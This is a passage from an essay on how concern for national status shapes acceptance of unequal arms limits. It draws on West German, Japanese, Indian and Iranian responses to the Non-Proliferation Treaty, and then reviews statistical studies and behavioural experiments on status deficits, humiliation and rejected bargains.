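On 7 April 1967 the West German government told other governments that an acceptable treaty should not divide states into privileged ones and ones with lesser rights. On 27 April Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, gave parliament the government's four criteria: free use of civilian nuclear energy, a clear link to disarmament, security, and no obstacle to European unification. Equal rank was no longer included. Bonn may have dropped it because no redrafting could achieve it, but its diplomats were evidently willing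 to bargain over everything else.

West Germany obtained substantial concessions, though it remained in the treaty's lower class, the states barred from having nuclear weapons. The United States declared that the treaty allowed NATO members to plan nuclear defence together and to have American warheads on their soil, and that a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. Inspections would work through EURATOM, the European nuclear agency to which West Germany already belonged.

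Meanwhile, pressure on West Germany to sign the treaty grew. *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018) explains that the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had signed, and that the United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko said that West Germany would have to sign whether it liked the treaty or not. A West German government analysis of September 1968 warned that staying out, combined with recent gains by the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), could lead to "complete international isolation". Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, thought the harm from not signing would be "objectively low", but he opposed the treaty and so had a reason to play it down.

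Few of the opponents changed their minds. An American diplomat reported in 1967 that not one of the top 50 or 60 West German politicians and officials supported the treaty. The decisive change was the election of September 1969, which brought Brandt to power as chancellor in a government without the conservatives. That spring, Thomas Hughes, the head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau, had predicted in a memorandum that West Germany's signature would depend on the result, and had singled out Strauss as the leading opponent. Brandt had argued in 1968 that his policy of détente with the Soviet bloc would not be credible unless West Germany signed. His government signed on 28 November 1969.

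At the ceremony in Washington, the American secretary of state reaffirmed the guarantees to West Germany. He also rejected a Soviet claim that the UN Charter allowed intervention there, stating that the Charter "confers no right to intervene by force unilaterally", according to the summary of the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 2 May 1975, partly because the EURATOM countries had agreed to settle the inspection rules with the IAEA first.

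In March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Kennedy that the Germans would not lose face if they gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily, along with many other states. He argued that a future nationalist leader could then not present the restrictions of 1954 as "another Versailles". German politicians made the comparison anyway, but it did not bring such a leader to power. The NPD campaigned against the treaty and won 4.3 per cent of the vote in 1969, too little to enter parliament.

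In 1965 Strauss warned that nuclear discrimination could produce "a new kind of Führer". He was also arguing for the fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members were considering running jointly. Some American officials shared his fear, but Washington abandoned the fleet, partly to get the treaty, and West German democracy survived. This gives governments some reason to doubt similar warnings from a negotiating partner.

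### Japan waits for equal inspections

Japan signed the treaty in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. When it signed, it complained that the treaty discriminated between states and asked the nuclear powers to end the discrimination by disarming. It held out for inspection terms as favourable as EURATOM's, and reached an understanding with the IAEA on this in 1975. That August the American and Japanese leaders publicly reaffirmed that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear as well as conventional attack.

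Japan made its demand about inspections partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern for its rank among the states without nuclear weapons. It could accept ranking below the five nuclear-weapon states more easily than ranking below West Germany.

Rohan Mukherjee told 9DASHLINE that Japan now mostly accepts a subordinate position to Washington, partly because its relative power is falling, and that rapid growth might make it more demanding. Japan's ratification of the treaty in 1976 does not fit this view easily, since it came after two decades of very fast growth, when Japan had become the world's second-largest market economy. One possible explanation is that Japan was gaining status elsewhere. In November 1975 it had attended the first summit of the leading industrial democracies, the group that became the G7.

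### Why India refused

India helped to negotiate the treaty and then refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. In Mukherjee's account, India challenged the nuclear order because it wanted recognition as a major power. The cut-off date permanently closed the class of nuclear-weapon states, and the rules were more lenient for those inside it, so his theory predicts that a rising power would resist. The date was especially galling because China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, only 26 months earlier. A treaty that permanently ranked India below China would have been hard to defend in Delhi even if neither country had wanted to use a bomb.

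But the two countries were also enemies. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. That year an Indian envoy visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for protection against nuclear attack and came home without a satisfactory guarantee. India then abstained on the Security Council resolution of 1968. India's doubts were reasonable, since any permanent member of the Council could veto the promised help, and the Beijing government gained a veto in 1971.

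Security concerns therefore explain why India needed a bomb or a protector, but not why it had no protector. In an interview with E-International Relations, Mukherjee argues that India avoids alliances because no American ally has equal status with the United States, even though an alliance would give it the cheap security that Western Europe and Japan enjoy. If this was already true in the 1960s, concern for status kept India out of the kind of alliance that made the treaty tolerable to West Germany. But India also had practical reasons to avoid an alliance, such as its dependence on aid and arms from both superpowers.

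Fear of China alone explains India's later behaviour poorly. India waited until 1974 to explode a device, which it described as peaceful, and until 1998 to test again and declare itself a nuclear power. For much of that time it put more energy into defending its right to have the bomb than into building one. Cost and the threat of sanctions probably contributed to the delay.

Justice is another possible motive. John Oates, who reviewed Mukherjee's book in 2023, points out that rising powers have also objected to the principles behind institutions, such as the "nuclear apartheid" of the NPT. A government that objected only to its own exclusion would lose interest in the principle once it was let in, and India has moved in that direction. Mukherjee finds that it now seeks the privileges of the great powers and shows less solidarity with other excluded countries. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters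 agreed to trade with India although it had not signed the treaty. India, which also badly needed the uranium, accepted inspections of its civilian reactors, kept its weapons, and became more comfortable with the existing order.

Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. Like India, they had fought recent wars and had no dependable nuclear protector. Pakistan offered for years to sign if India did, which suggests that it was worried about India rather than about ranking below the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. China and France were among those five but did not join until 1992. Their higher status was evidently not enough to bring them in sooner, because both distrusted a treaty that the superpowers had designed.

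### Iran and the right to enrich

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and accepts, at least officially, that it may not have nuclear weapons. Its dispute with the United States is about enrichment, which raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium. Most power stations need uranium with a share of 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the treaty's right to civilian nuclear energy as including enrichment, while American governments have often denied that there is a right to enrich.

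Iranian officials mostly make legal arguments, but they have also spoken of pride. In July 2025, a month after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Fox News that enrichment was an achievement of Iran's scientists and now "a question of national pride". In October 2026 Iran refused to send any of its enriched uranium abroad and called it the national wealth of its people, according to the Indian news site Andhrajyothy (2026).

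By then the dispute had led to a much larger war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, Iran's official news agency said that a final agreement should include the right to enrich and let Iran keep the enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding, but by 21 October the talks were again deadlocked over the nuclear programme and there was still no permanent truce, according to *Обогащенный уран стал яблоком раздора* (2026) in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета.

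A month later the talks were still stuck on the stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports that on 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 per cent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets one.

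In the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits that applied to no other country. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for fifteen years, and it shipped most of its stockpile to Russia. In return it got relief from sanctions, and it could tell its public that the world had recognised Iranian enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018.

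Continued enrichment in 2015 brought Iran little electricity, because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor. Pride and the option of a bomb are therefore likelier reasons for Iran's insistence on enrichment. Its refusal to give up the stockpile is weaker evidence of pride. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, in June 2025. Iran has been bombed twice and has seen one deal collapse, so it has obvious reasons to keep such material as a deterrent or a bargaining chip.

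The right to enrich uranium is also partly a matter of rank. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. A ban on Iranian enrichment would put Iran in a third class, below countries that are formally its equals under the NPT. Iran has lived for more than half a century with the treaty's main inequality, which it shares with about 180 other states, but it objects strongly to a restriction that applies only to Iran.

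### With only two parties

Macmillan's remedy was for other states to share the lower status, which is impossible when a treaty limits only two rivals. West Germany could point to Sweden and Canada as states in the same class, and even Japan in 1922 had a higher limit than France and Italy. In a two-party treaty, the state with the lower limit ranks second and has no other members to compare itself with.

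The cut-off date also worked better in the NPT than it would between rivals, who could still compare their public totals even if a date explained them. In the NPT, the date made a country's rank depend on the past and implied no judgement of its worth or future strength, although that did not help India. The Interim Agreement of 1972 likewise froze roughly what each side had built or started by a certain date, but Senator Jackson still compared the two totals and called the result "sub-parity".

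Protection is harder still to reproduce. West Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons under the guarantee of the United States, which the treaty allowed to keep its own, so the inequality helped keep them safe. A rival cannot offer the same protection because it is the source of the danger, but it can offer trade, technology or limits on its own most threatening forces. The United States accepted a limit of this kind in 1922, when it agreed not to fortify its Pacific bases.

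Both superpowers and most of its neighbours pressed West Germany to sign. By October 1969 only six European states had not signed, the foreign secretary told the British parliament (Hansard, 1969). In a negotiation between the two strongest states, no stronger state can press the reluctant one. The other side can threaten a race, but the threat loses much of its force if the reluctant government expects to do well in it, or convincingly says it does.

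## Statistical studies of status, humiliation and conflict

West Germany, Japan and India responded differently to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each response has several possible explanations. Some political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of status by comparing many more states over almost two centuries. They ask whether states that receive too little recognition, or that lose territory under duress, start more conflicts. None of them counted refusals of arms limits, so their findings are only indirect evidence about treaties.

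### Measuring status with embassies

Researchers infer how governments rank one another from their behaviour, usually from where they place embassies, because few governments can afford one in every capital. In the 1960s researchers began to count the diplomats each state received and to use the total as a measure of its status. They compared this with the state's military and industrial strength, which they used as a measure of the status it would feel it deserved.

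The early studies that Jonathan Renshon lists in his *Introduction* (2017) to *Fighting for Status* had conflicting results. A study of 26 states from 1820 to 1964 found that larger mismatches between strength and recognition were followed by more war about fifteen years later. A study of ten European powers found no relationship, and one of all states from 1946 to 1965 found less conflict when mismatches were larger. Renshon points out that these studies tested different hypotheses on different states and periods, so they do not really refute one another.

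Renshon's own measure is the status deficit, the amount by which a state's recognition falls short of its material strength. Norland, an invented state in a system of 40, illustrates a simple version. A common index of strength averages a state's share of six world totals. Norland has 3 per cent of the population, 4 per cent of the urban population, 8 per cent of iron and steel production, 7 per cent of energy use, 6 per cent of soldiers and 8 per cent of military spending. Its average is 36 ÷ 6 = 6 per cent, which ranks it fifth in strength. It hosts 20 embassies, which ranks it fourteenth in recognition. Its status deficit is therefore 14 − 5 = 9 places.

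A network measure also depends on which states sent the embassies. Suppose an embassy from one of the ten best-connected states counts double. Norland hosts 20 embassies, but only two come from the top ten, so it scores 2 × 2 + 18 = 22. Its neighbour Sudland hosts 16, but nine come from the top ten, so it scores 9 × 2 + 7 = 25. Norland drops to seventeenth on this measure. Real network programs repeat the calculation many times because each sender's weight depends on the embassies it receives.

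In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) also argues that states compare themselves mostly with a local group. He identifies these groups with a program that finds clusters of states with dense ties to one another. If Norland ranks first in strength and second in recognition among the eight states in its cluster, its deficit almost disappears.

| Comparison | Material rank | Diplomatic rank | Deficit |
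|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 states, embassies count equally | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| All 40 states, embassies weighted by sender | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Local group of 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The choice of comparison group therefore decides whether Norland has a grievance at all.

Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2006), in *Power Positions*, instead built the network from states' shared membership of international organisations from 1885 to 1992, and found that large differences in prestige were associated with less conflict. This doesn't contradict Renshon, because they measured gaps between states and he measured the gap between one state's strength and its recognition. Montgomery (2025), in *Relationally Challenged*, has since criticised scholars for inferring networks from common memberships instead of using direct ties, a criticism that doesn't apply to embassy data.

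### Deficits and the starting of wars

Renshon combined the embassy data with records of wars and militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. States with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start both wars and disputes. Deficits measured within a state's local group predicted conflict better than deficits measured across the whole world, which is his main evidence that comparison with peers matters.

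Renshon also found that states that started conflicts rose in the diplomatic ranking over the next five and ten years, as did states that won them. Joslyn Barnhart notes in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* by Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), a discussion of Renshon's book, that starting a conflict raised a state's rank almost as much as starting and winning one. She suggests that a state may gain rank by acting as high-ranking states do. But dissatisfied states also tend to start conflicts they can win, so some of the apparent gain from starting a conflict may come from winning it.

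Ward objected that nobody has shown that leaving an institution raises a state's rank. Renshon's finding shows that at least one kind of defiance, starting a war, can raise it, though leaving a treaty is much less dramatic.

Robert Trager, another participant in the discussion, wondered whether some of the results follow from the definition of a status deficit. Renshon found, for example, that dissatisfied states attack relatively weak states of about equal status. Norland has the fifth-strongest economy and army but only the fourteenth-highest diplomatic rank. Most states with a similar diplomatic rank will be weaker than Norland, so it would fit the pattern even if its leaders never thought about status.

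A related difficulty is that, among equally strong states, a larger deficit just means a lower diplomatic rank. Let M be a state's material rank, R its diplomatic rank and D = R − M its deficit. If a researcher controls for strength by estimating the risk of conflict as a + bD + cM, substituting for D gives a + bR + (c − b)M, so b is the coefficient on diplomatic rank. States with a low diplomatic rank for their strength may feel slighted, but they may also be revolutionary regimes or countries that others already consider dangerous, and governments sometimes close embassies because they expect trouble.

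Renshon added case studies partly to check what leaders were thinking, but historians disagree about the cases too. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it "would henceforth have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as concern for status, while Jack Levy, who introduced the discussion, reads it as fear of losing influence and allies. Levy notes that Sazonov's report to the tsar the next day was mostly about the balance of power.

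### Great powers that lost territory

In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Barnhart studied what states do after a visible humiliation. She collected data on 891 territorial changes between 1816 and 2000. After exclusions, 105 were losses through force or the threat of force, and 140 were voluntary losses. She then examined how often states tried to seize territory in the following twenty years.

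Barnhart's unit of analysis is a pair of states in a given year. Potential aggressors that had suffered no coerced loss of territory in the past twenty years attempted a seizure in 0.21 per cent of years. Those that had suffered one did so in 0.68 per cent, about three times as often. Much of this difference reflects the kinds of states involved, since large empires both lose and take more land. When Barnhart compared each pair only with itself over time and controlled for other influences, the odds of an attempt were about 1.5 times as high after a coerced loss.

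The effect was strongest among great powers. In separate tests, Barnhart compared the same states in the twenty years before and after a loss. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if losses had no effect.

| States compared before and after a coerced loss | Cases | Change in rate of attempted seizures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 35 | +18.9% | .16 |
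| Great powers | 10 | +48% | .01 |
| Great powers, excluding revenge on the state that took the land | 7 | +43% | .02 |

The result for all states could easily be due to chance. The result for great powers is much less likely to be, but it is based on ten cases, and a few French and Russian episodes could account for much of it.

Great powers rarely took revenge on the state that had humiliated them. Of their 126 attempts to seize territory, 118 targeted third parties, usually much weaker ones. France, for example, lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and took Tunisia in 1881. Barnhart argues that a humiliated great power first recovers its strength and then chooses a safe way to show that it still belongs among the great powers. Deterrence doesn't explain the pattern well, because conquering a weak country is a poor way to frighten a strong rival.

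Joseph Parent offers a simpler explanation in *Roundtable XXIII-48* by Rathbun, Larson and colleagues (2022), a discussion of Barnhart's 2020 book on humiliation. He observes that the European empires expanded in similar ways in the late nineteenth century, though only one of them had lost the Franco-Prussian War.

Barnhart's main check addresses this concern. If losses and seizures go together only because both cluster in turbulent decades, states that lost territory should also have made more seizures beforehand. She found no such link, and in some earlier periods these states had made unusually few seizures. This counts against Parent's explanation but creates another problem, because a return to normal activity after a quiet period would also look like a reaction to the loss.

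Voluntary losses of land had no significant effect on later aggression, which is the finding most relevant to arms limits. It suggests that states react to coercion more than to having less. But states that gave up land voluntarily often received money or other land in exchange, so they had less to resent or recover. Signing an arms limit also differs from giving up land, because the state keeps what it has but accepts a cap on it.

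Barnhart found similar results for defeat in war. Her book finds that defeated states were 42 per cent more likely than others to initiate conflict over the next ten years. In *The Consequences of Defeat* (2021), she found that they also started more disputes than states that had fought to a draw, which suggests that the experience of war alone does not explain the difference. Masterson, who wrote the Weibo study and took part in the discussion of Barnhart's book, points out that defeat changes a country's economy, politics and military doctrine as well as its pride. Statistical controls cannot remove all of these effects.

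Barnhart considers post-war treaties that impose lasting restrictions especially humiliating, but her territorial data are a poor record of how states respond to them. She left out all losses between 1914 and 1919, including Germany's at Versailles. A count of territorial seizures would also miss responses that take no land, such as Russia's repudiation of the Black Sea naval ban. The Treaty of Paris of 1856 had barred Russia, along with Turkey, from keeping a war fleet there. Russia repudiated the ban in 1870, the year in which its capabilities returned to their pre-defeat level by Barnhart's measure. The timing fits her theory well, but it also fits a purely military explanation, because France, one of the victors of 1856, was losing a war to Prussia and could not enforce the treaty.

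### Whether costly bids for status succeed

In *The Making of International Status*, Duque (2025) examines what earns a state recognition, by analysing which states have exchanged embassies worldwide since the early nineteenth century. According to Krakowski, a reviewer of the book, Duque finds that states seldom gain status by developing nuclear weapons or adopting human rights conventions. Closeness to the Western core of the international system and its values matters more. States that already have many embassies also tend to attract more.

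The main check is to model the ties between states as well as their attributes. A simple comparison might treat recognition that Britain or France already had as an effect of the bomb. Duque's theory instead attributes such standing to relationships that go back to nineteenth-century industrialisation and empire. The finding is about whether bids for status succeed, and the effect is close to zero for the typical bid.

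If Duque is right, a state that accepted fewer weapons than its rival might lose little standing abroad, because its standing did not come from its weapons. This is consistent with Mercer's doubts about prestige, though governments may not share those doubts.

Duque's result is hard to reconcile with Renshon's finding that starting a conflict raises a state's rank. Perhaps war attracts more attention than a weapons programme. States may also open embassies for reasons other than esteem. In *Dependent Diplomacy*, Kinne (2014) argues that states send missions to capitals that already host many, partly because these are good places to gather information. A country that has just started a war is also worth watching, so other states could open embassies there even if they do not respect it more.

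Trade and geography also affect how many embassies a state hosts. Belgium hosts embassies from most of the world partly because the European Union and NATO have their headquarters in Brussels. The count hardly varies at the top of the ranking. Most states already keep embassies in both Washington and Beijing, and few would close one because the United States or China had signed an unequal treaty. Embassy counts would therefore probably not show any loss of status from such a treaty, even a widely reported one.

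### The offers that nobody made

A direct test would need a record of arms limits that governments offered, accepted and rejected, with a separate entry for each offer to each government. Renshon, Barnhart and Duque did not build one because they were studying conflict and recognition. Five offers from the naval and missile talks show why the numbers alone would be misleading.

| Offer | Government responding | Its limit as share of the other side's | Response |
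|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship ratio, 1921 | Japan | 60% | Accepted |
| Common upper limit for navies, 1934 | United States | 100% | Rejected |
| Missile launchers, April 1970 | Soviet Union | 100% | Rejected |
| Launchers and bombers, autumn 1974 | United States | 92% | Rejected |
| Lower common ceiling, March 1977 | Soviet Union | 100% | Rejected |

In this small selection, governments rejected every offer of equality and accepted the most unequal terms. This doesn't show that governments prefer inequality, because equality would have required the United States to give up its lead over Japan in 1934 and the Soviet Union to make the larger cuts in 1977.

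A useful dataset would therefore have to record what each government expected to happen without a treaty, using estimates made before its decision. It would also need the wording of the limit, whether it was public, who drafted it, what the government would receive in return, and who at home could block the deal. Researchers would then have to track whether each government that accepted a limit later cheated or left the treaty.

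Such a dataset would have to be fairly large. If governments accepted 60 per cent of offers with one kind of wording and 30 per cent with another, a researcher would need about 40 independent offers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The SALT talks alone produced many offers, but the same two governments made them all, and each offer depended on the last.

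Even a complete list of offers would leave out the treaties that governments never proposed because they expected a refusal. Suppose that, of 100 possible unequal limits, the weaker side would refuse 60 out of concern for rank and accept 40. If the stronger side foresees 50 of the refusals and does not propose those limits, it makes 50 offers, of which ten are refused. The recorded refusal rate is then 20 per cent, when the true rate is 60. The bias could be worse if the stronger side also offers proud governments generous compensation. They would then accept about as often as others, and pride would seem to have no effect, although it had raised the compensation in every deal with them.

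Researchers can find some of the missing proposals in archives, such as the unequal launcher deal that Kissinger raised privately with Schlesinger in August 1974. But governments usually keep such papers secret for decades, and officials may never write down an idea that everyone considers hopeless. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which offers people receive.

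## Experiments on humiliation, fairness and rejected bargains

The best-known experiment on rejected bargains is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the split, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so every rejection of such an offer needs another explanation.

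### Refusing free money

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses. Proposers offer 41.5 per cent of the money on average, and most often half. The lowest offer that responders will accept averages 27.1 per cent. Responders reject only 16 per cent of offers, largely because proposers seldom make very low ones. In one laboratory study with fairly high rejection rates, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, responders rejected 57 per cent of offers of 3 euros out of 10, 76 per cent of 2-euro offers and 88 per cent of 1-euro offers.

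Whether people accept an unequal offer can depend on what else the proposer could have offered. In the experiments reported in *Fairness overrides reputation*, proposers could either keep 8 units and give 2 or choose one fixed alternative. Responders rejected the 8–2 split most often when the alternative was 5–5, and much less often when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten. Accepting left the responder with 2 and the proposer with 8 in both cases, so a dislike of getting less than the proposer cannot explain the difference. Responders were apparently judging what the choice revealed about the proposer. If governments react similarly, a lower limit will offend them more when the rival could easily have offered an equal one.

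In a small study, *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, participants rejected unfair offers more often when they had been led to expect fair ones. Responders reject offers somewhat less often when the total sum is larger. Proposers do not seem to exploit this, since *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) found that the size of the stakes had almost no effect on offers.

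Japan's naval limit in 1922 was 37.5 per cent of the combined American and Japanese total. Most responders in the ultimatum game would accept that share of a sum of money, but most would refuse the 10 per cent that a treaty fixing compute at 9 to 1 would offer the weaker side. However, players in the game have done nothing to earn the money, while a state with a large fleet has paid for it. Rejection is also an unusually efficient punishment in the game, because refusing 2 euros costs the proposer 8, whereas a state that refuses a treaty may hurt itself as much as its rival.

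### Humiliation and the cost of fighting

Historians cannot easily isolate humiliation from the other effects of a lost war. Masterson (2022), in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, tried to isolate it by making people feel humiliated about something unrelated to politics. Masterson's 2020 dissertation contains an earlier version of the research and describes the two experiments in detail.

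In spring 2018 Masterson asked 804 American adults online to write about a time they felt humiliated, a time they felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. The participants then read that a country had invaded a smaller neighbour, and said whether the United States should send troops. Masterson told some that intervention would be very costly and others that it would not. Some also read that America's status in the world was at stake.

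The warning about high costs lowered support for intervention by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who read that warning, humiliation raised support by 0.076, almost cancelling the warning's effect. Humiliation had no detectable effect when the costs were low, and shame had none in either case.

The figure of 0.076 is Masterson's estimate of the part of the essays' effect that came through reported humiliation. It is not the simple difference between people who wrote about humiliation and those who wrote about groceries, because the humiliation essays also provoked other emotions, such as anger and fear. The estimate could be wrong if some other trait made people both report more humiliation and favour intervention.

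Masterson expected humiliation to make people worry more about losing status, but found no support for this. Mentioning America's status made no difference to support for intervention, and humiliation had about the same effect with or without that mention. The single sentence about status may have been too weak to matter. But if Masterson is right, humiliation makes people give less weight to what they would lose in a fight without making them care more about rank, and that could still prevent a treaty. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that ignored the 8 units it would lose in an arms race would demand at least 20 units instead of 12.

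The second experiment used real money. Masterson recruited 196 people at a university in the American Midwest and paired them in a game in which each player could attack or keep the peace. If both kept the peace, each earned 6 dollars. When war was costly, even attacking an opponent who did not fight back earned a player only 5 dollars, so attacking made no financial sense. Humiliation still made people more likely to attack, though by less than 3 percentage points. When war was cheap, humiliation again had no detectable effect.

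Rathbun and colleagues note that Barnhart's book on humiliation also includes survey experiments. Masterson objects that Barnhart's humiliated groups read about international events that the comparison group did not, so the events themselves might have changed their views. Masterson's own design avoids this problem, but only by studying private humiliation, such as a bad memory from school, which may not affect people in the same way as an insult to their country.

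### The jump at fifty per cent

Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War* (2016), come closer to the question of unequal limits. In 2012 they asked 2,500 American adults to imagine a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich area of the Arctic. They randomly varied the share of the territory that the president obtained in a settlement, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. In other versions the two countries fought a war that killed about 1,500 soldiers on each side, and the winner took the whole area. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

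Approval was 29 per cent when the United States got none of the area and 80 per cent when it got half. More than half of this increase, 29 points, came when the share rose from 40 to 50 per cent. Respondents hardly distinguished between getting nothing and getting 30 per cent. Approval was lower when the United States took the whole area, at 66 per cent, than when it got half.

A president who wanted to be popular would therefore take large risks to get an equal share. A guaranteed 40 per cent of the territory earned about 51 per cent approval. A coin toss between half the territory and nothing would average (80 + 29) ÷ 2 = 54.5 per cent approval, but only 25 per cent of the territory. A government with such a public might reject a good unequal offer and hold out for equality, even if it was more likely than not to end up with nothing.

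These results suggest that Kissinger's fear of a political backlash in 1974 was reasonable. Brezhnev's offer that year would have given the United States 48 per cent of the combined launchers and bombers. But Gottfried and Trager did not test any share between 40 and 50 per cent, so it is unclear whether approval falls as soon as the split becomes unequal or only at a larger gap.

They also wrote the scenario so that neither country had a better claim to the territory, which made an equal split the obvious fair result. They warn that a dispute with a different history might have a different fair division. Weapons and chips differ from the territory in this way, because each side has already built or bought its own. People who think a state has earned its lead might accept an unequal limit as fair, particularly if they live in that state.

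### Threats and the wish to resist

Gottfried and Trager also varied what the Russian leader said. In one version the leader threatened to enforce Russia's rights "on the battlefield", and in the other he called for negotiations with international participation. For settlements that gave the United States less than half, the threat lowered approval from 38.2 to 31.5 per cent. The threat also raised approval of a victorious war from 28 to 46 per cent.

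After the moderate statement, every settlement was more popular than war, even one that gave Russia everything. After the threat, a president who was offered 20 per cent of the territory would gain approval by fighting if the chance of victory was at least 40 per cent. The terms were identical, so the difference came from the threat. On this evidence, threats such as Admiral Jones's warning to Japan in 1927 make the same ratio harder for a government to accept.

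In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) examined how people react to force itself. They gave Americans a scenario in which American and Chinese military planes confronted each other over the East China Sea. In the basic version, 40 per cent were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 64 per cent in a version where the Chinese attacked and killed an American pilot.

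An attack also shows that the other side is hostile, which is a sensible reason to be more willing to fight. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which the planes flew dangerously close and collided by chance. Respondents judged China's intentions and strength about the same as when the planes narrowly missed each other, but they still wanted a stronger response. Losing a pilot made people more determined only when it happened in a confrontation with China, not when the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol. This resembles Barnhart's finding that states reacted to coerced losses of territory but not to voluntary ones.

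Death in a military confrontation is much more upsetting than a treaty limit. The findings are more relevant to how negotiators present a limit than to whether people will tolerate a lower one.

### A textbook passage in China

In a study published in 2023, Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao tested the official story of national humiliation on 1,890 urban Chinese internet users. One group read a textbook account that portrayed the Boxers as heroes, and a second read a balanced account by Chinese historians that included the Boxers' violence. A third read about the Chinese women's volleyball team winning Olympic gold, and a fourth read about interior design. Jinwen Wu has since replicated their analysis.

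The textbook account raised respondents' sense of national victimhood by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. It also made them more suspicious of foreign governments and more supportive of hardline policies, particularly in the trade dispute with the United States and over American sanctions on Huawei. It did not change their affection for China. The balanced account had no significant effect on the sense of victimhood.

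Xu and Zhao found an effect on victimhood of 0.2 standard deviations among people without a degree and no significant effect among graduates. Education may make people more sceptical, but the sample was too small to settle this. Each group contained only about 190 graduates, so the margin of error was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The true effect among graduates could be zero or as large as among non-graduates.

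According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 41 per cent of the sample had post-secondary education, compared with 7 per cent of the Chinese population. The average effect might therefore be larger across the country. The researchers also note that respondents had heard the official story for years, so one more passage could add only a little to its influence.

None of these respondents had to judge a compromise. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston came closer in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), which used a hypothetical crisis to study how the Chinese public would react to a retreat. They found that leaders could soften public disapproval with some justifications and face-saving policies. Masterson later tried to repeat the humiliation experiment in China but could not, because questions about hypothetical international crises, which researchers could still ask in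 2016, had become too politically sensitive.

### Whether leaders behave like respondents

Brad LeVeck and colleagues had experienced policymakers play the ultimatum game. According to UC San Diego, the group was more likely than ordinary people to reject low offers, and those with the most years of experience were the most likely to do so. The policymakers also made more equal offers to one another, apparently because they expected low ones to be rejected.

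This may reflect the officials' experience rather than greater pride. Someone who bargains with the same partners for years has good reason to reject low offers, because accepting one invites more, and experienced negotiators may have carried this habit into the game. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that professionals will accept whatever leaves them better off.

Emotional effects may be weaker in government. Masterson's participants made their choices soon after writing their essays, while a cabinet can discuss a treaty for months and ask advisers what an arms race would cost. Masterson leaves open whether institutions and group decisions reduce the effect of humiliation. But a calm leader may still have to satisfy an angry public. Gottfried and Trager assume this when they use approval to measure a president's incentives, an assumption that fits an American president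 facing an election better than the Chinese leadership.

### Support for talks and support for a lower number

Americans strongly favour arms control in polls. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed 1,000 adults in autumn 2023 for *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*. Only 14 per cent opposed talks with Russia on a treaty to replace New START, and 88 per cent supported talks with China. Support for talks with Russia varied little among Democrats, Republicans and independents, from 84 to 88 per cent. The Peace Research Center Prague found similar support in a survey of 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

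These figures do not show whether Americans would accept a lower limit than Russia or China, because the questions mentioned no terms and respondents could each imagine a treaty they liked. Most also knew little about the subject, and only 15 per cent could say with confidence what New START dealt with. The objection to a treaty that respondents chose most often was that the other side would cheat. About a tenth chose the objection that no treaty should restrict the size of the American arsenal.

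Support for arms control falls sharply when a question mentions giving something up. In 2019 CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that more than eight in ten Americans wanted to keep arms treaties with Russia. Defense One (2019) reported that only a third of respondents in a poll that year favoured unilateral cuts to American strategic warheads. An unequal treaty lies between these two proposals, since the other side would also accept a limit.

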